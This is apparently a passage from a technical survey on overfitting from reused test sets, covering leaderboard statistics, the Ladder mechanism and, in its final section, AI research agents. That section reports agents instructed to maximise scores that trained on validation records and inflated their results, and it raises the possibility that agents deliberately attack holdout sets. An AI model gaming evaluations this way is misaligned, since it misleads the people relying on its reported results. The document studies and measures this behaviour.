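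Changes in rank are a less reliable sign of overfitting, because chance can reorder competitors whose true scores are close. On a leaderboard for ranking documents, *MS MARCO* (2021) found that the top system on 5,793 public queries ranked third or fourth on average, depending on the measure, on 45 private queries. With so few private queries, this could easily happen without any overfitting.

### Similar models and many classes

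One proposed reason for the small effects is that researchers keep submitting similar models. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of the images, compared with the 62 per cent expected if classifiers with the same accuracies made independent errors.

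Similar classifiers disagree on few images, so if one's score is accurate, the other's is unlikely to be far off. The union bound ignores this overlap and adds up the probabilities that each score is inaccurate, as if no two scores could be inaccurate on the same test set. For classifiers fixed in advance with 75.6 per cent accuracy, the union bound guarantees with 95 per cent probability that about 257,000 scores on 50,000 images are all within 1 percentage point of their true values. Taking the similarity into account raises this number about fourfold.

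For adaptive submissions, the similarity has to extend to the whole tree of classifiers the analyst might have submitted. Mania and colleagues prove that the error of exact scores can then grow as k^(1/4) instead of √k, the same improvement that Gaussian noise achieves. But for 1,000 submissions to ImageNet, every classifier in the tree would have to agree with one of a limited set of reference classifiers on about 99.98 per cent of images. Agreement of 85 per cent between published models does not show that this condition holds.

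Vitaly Feldman, Roy Frostig and Moritz Hardt showed that the number of classes matters as well. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, they consider an analyst with no prior knowledge of the labels in a problem with m equally likely classes. The analyst's true accuracy is then always 1/m. After k exact scores on n records, the measured accuracy exceeds 1/m by at most the order of

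max( √( k · ln n / (nm) ), k · ln n / n ).

The proof again counts the classifiers in the tree, about n^k in total. Each gets any given label right with probability 1/m. When m is large, the number of correct labels varies less than in a series of fair coin tosses, so a union bound gives a smaller margin. As long as the square-root term is larger, the number of queries the analyst needs to reach the same gap is proportional to m.

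That range ends at about n/m queries, which is only 50 for ImageNet with its 1,000 classes. Beyond it, the bound grows in proportion to k, but the paper's attack that achieves this growth requires an impractical amount of computation. The paper's efficient attack, a weighted vote, produces a gap of only order √(k/n)/m.

Real analysts also know a lot about the labels. Someone with a decent ImageNet classifier can restrict the attack to the two most likely labels for each image, which reduces 1,000 classes to two. The best attack of this kind inflated the score by about 3 points with 5,000 queries. On a two-class problem with the same number of records and no prior knowledge, a majority vote would inflate it by about 10 points. Having many classes therefore slows the attack but does not prevent it.

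Zrnic and Hardt showed that analysts whose memory fades would also overfit less. The evidence is not enough to determine how much each of these explanations contributes.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a leaderboard that stays accurate even if the competitors are hostile. Their mechanism, the Ladder, reveals a new score only when it beats the best one so far by a clear margin. The organiser chooses a step size γ, and the mechanism handles each submission as follows:

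1. It computes the classifier's error rate on the sample.
2. If this rate is more than γ below the best released so far, it releases the new rate, rounded to a multiple of γ.
3. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best.

Let R_t be the number it displays after t submissions. The leaderboard error is the largest value, over all t up to k, of

| lowest true error rate among the first t classifiers − R_t |.

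Every improvement lowers the displayed rate by at least γ, so there can be only about 1/γ improvements. A list of when they occurred and which rates the mechanism released determines the entire history, and there are at most (4k/γ)^(1/γ + 2) such lists. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, the leaderboard error is then at most

α = γ + √( ( (1/γ + 2) · ln(4k/γ) + 1 + ln(1/β) ) / 2n ),

except with probability β. With 50,000 records, β = 0.05 and γ = 0.035, this is 0.10 for 10,000 submissions and 0.11 for a million. The best choice of γ gives an error of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* cites a later version with added noise that improves this to (ln k)^(3/5)/n^(2/5). No leaderboard can do better than order √(ln k/n), even if all classifiers are fixed in advance.

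This guarantee is weaker than population accuracy because the Ladder does not estimate the error of every submission. If the best error rate so far is 12 per cent, classifiers with error rates of 11 and 40 per cent may both get the reply "12 per cent". The limit of about n² adaptive queries therefore does not apply. The Ladder satisfies post hoc generalisation, since the union bound covers every classifier that could have been submitted, including those whose scores it withholds, but it lacks sample accuracy. It works for a competition, where only the leader's score matters, but not for a hospital that wants the value of each statistic it queries.

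A practical variant of the Ladder sets the margin automatically. It releases a score if the improvement exceeds s/√n, where s is the standard deviation, over the n test records, of the difference in errors between the new classifier and the previous best. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality through this variant. The ranking hardly changed, and the few swaps among the top ten were not statistically significant. The Ladder would therefore have done little harm, but the competition had too little overfitting to test how well it protects against overfitting.

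The Ladder is less effective if one competitor can use several accounts, each with its own best score. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that M accounts require a sample of order M/α³, up to logarithmic factors. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that leads to severe overfitting on small samples.

Blum and Hardt also suggest that researchers may follow the Ladder without knowing it. If they look only at whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, they learn little more from exact scores than the Ladder would reveal.

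### Language models and automated analysts

The ImageNet and Kaggle studies cover work done before 2020. Some newer benchmarks have far smaller test sets. The ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning competition, used a private set of 100 tasks. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the organisers' estimate that they had reported about 10,000 scores on this set by 2024. Even if 10,000 systems were fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee only that their scores on 100 tasks were within 25 percentage points of their true accuracy. Reporting so many scores creates a risk of overfitting, but the number of scores does not show how much occurred.

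*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) directly measures whether AI agents that carry out machine learning research overfit a reused validation set. Agents based on the language model Claude worked to improve models on eight datasets, from census records to language modelling. Each agent repeatedly changed its training program, submitted the resulting model and received the model's exact score on a hidden validation set. After up to several hundred attempts, validation scores were still close to scores on fresh data for all eight datasets.

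In a second experiment, the agents learned only whether each submission had beaten the previous best, which is one bit of feedback. They did at least as well on fresh data as the agents that received exact scores. With at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, the number of possible histories up to the seventh improvement is at most about 14 million. For 5,000 validation records, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give a margin of 4.7 points, compared with about 20 points for 50 exact scores. The measured gaps on the five classification datasets were between 0.0 and 1.9 points, and a sharper version of the bound limited them to at most 2.5 points.

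Bertran and colleagues attribute the small gaps to the fact that successful strategies can be described briefly. They had another agent summarise each improved model in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A fresh agent, which had the training data but no access to the validation set, then built a model from the summary. For 38 of 41 improvements, the rebuilt model was at most 5 per cent worse than the original in relative terms. The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation records, it allows an error of 20 percentage points, and it covers only the rebuilt model.

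The results were very different when agents could read the validation records. Bertran and colleagues told these agents to maximise the validation score at all costs, and made some tasks easier to exploit by using smaller validation sets or wrong labels. For 38 of 102 improvements, the validation result was more than 10 per cent better, in relative terms, than the result on fresh data. These gaps arose because the agents had trained their models on the validation records, so limiting the scores would not have helped. Rebuilding the models from short summaries exposed all 38 cases, with six false alarms among the other 64.

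Agents' measurements of their own progress can also be misleading. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (*AIRA2*, 2026) ran agents for up to 72 hours on 30 Kaggle competitions. In one version, the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores. In the other, a separate program scored every model on the same hidden records and used another hidden set to choose the final submission. The table shows the average position among the competitors, on a scale where 100 is first place.

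| Who measures progress | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The agents, on validation data they choose | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| A separate program, on fixed hidden records | 71.8 | 76.0 |

If the agents had overfitted to the fixed records, choosing the final submission on those records should have given worse results over time. The results kept improving, and choosing on the unused set made little difference. Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore blame lucky data splits and faulty scoring programs for the decline that earlier studies had attributed to overfitting. Choosing the submission with the best final test score would have gained about 4 more places out of 100, but part of that gain would remain even without overfitting, because such a choice also benefits from chance in the test set.

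*Compiled Agency* (2026), a study of coding agents that write game-playing programs, reports a less reassuring finding. Its validation results match what the theory predicts for reused holdouts.

The earlier reassurance thus also applies to agents that see only scores, if someone else computes the scores on thousands of fixed, hidden records and the agents make at most a few hundred attempts. On a two-class problem with 50,000 validation records, even a deliberate majority-vote attack with 300 queries would produce a gap of only about 2.5 points between accuracy on the validation records and accuracy on new data. An agent that runs for months could make far more queries.

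An agent's intentions may also differ from those of a human researcher. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt argue that the effective attacks on ImageNet are too sophisticated for a well-intentioned practitioner to carry out by accident. An agent ordered to raise a score by any means might carry one out on purpose. The experiments of Bertran and colleagues do not settle whether it would, because every agent with such orders could read the validation records directly and had no need to extract them from the scores.
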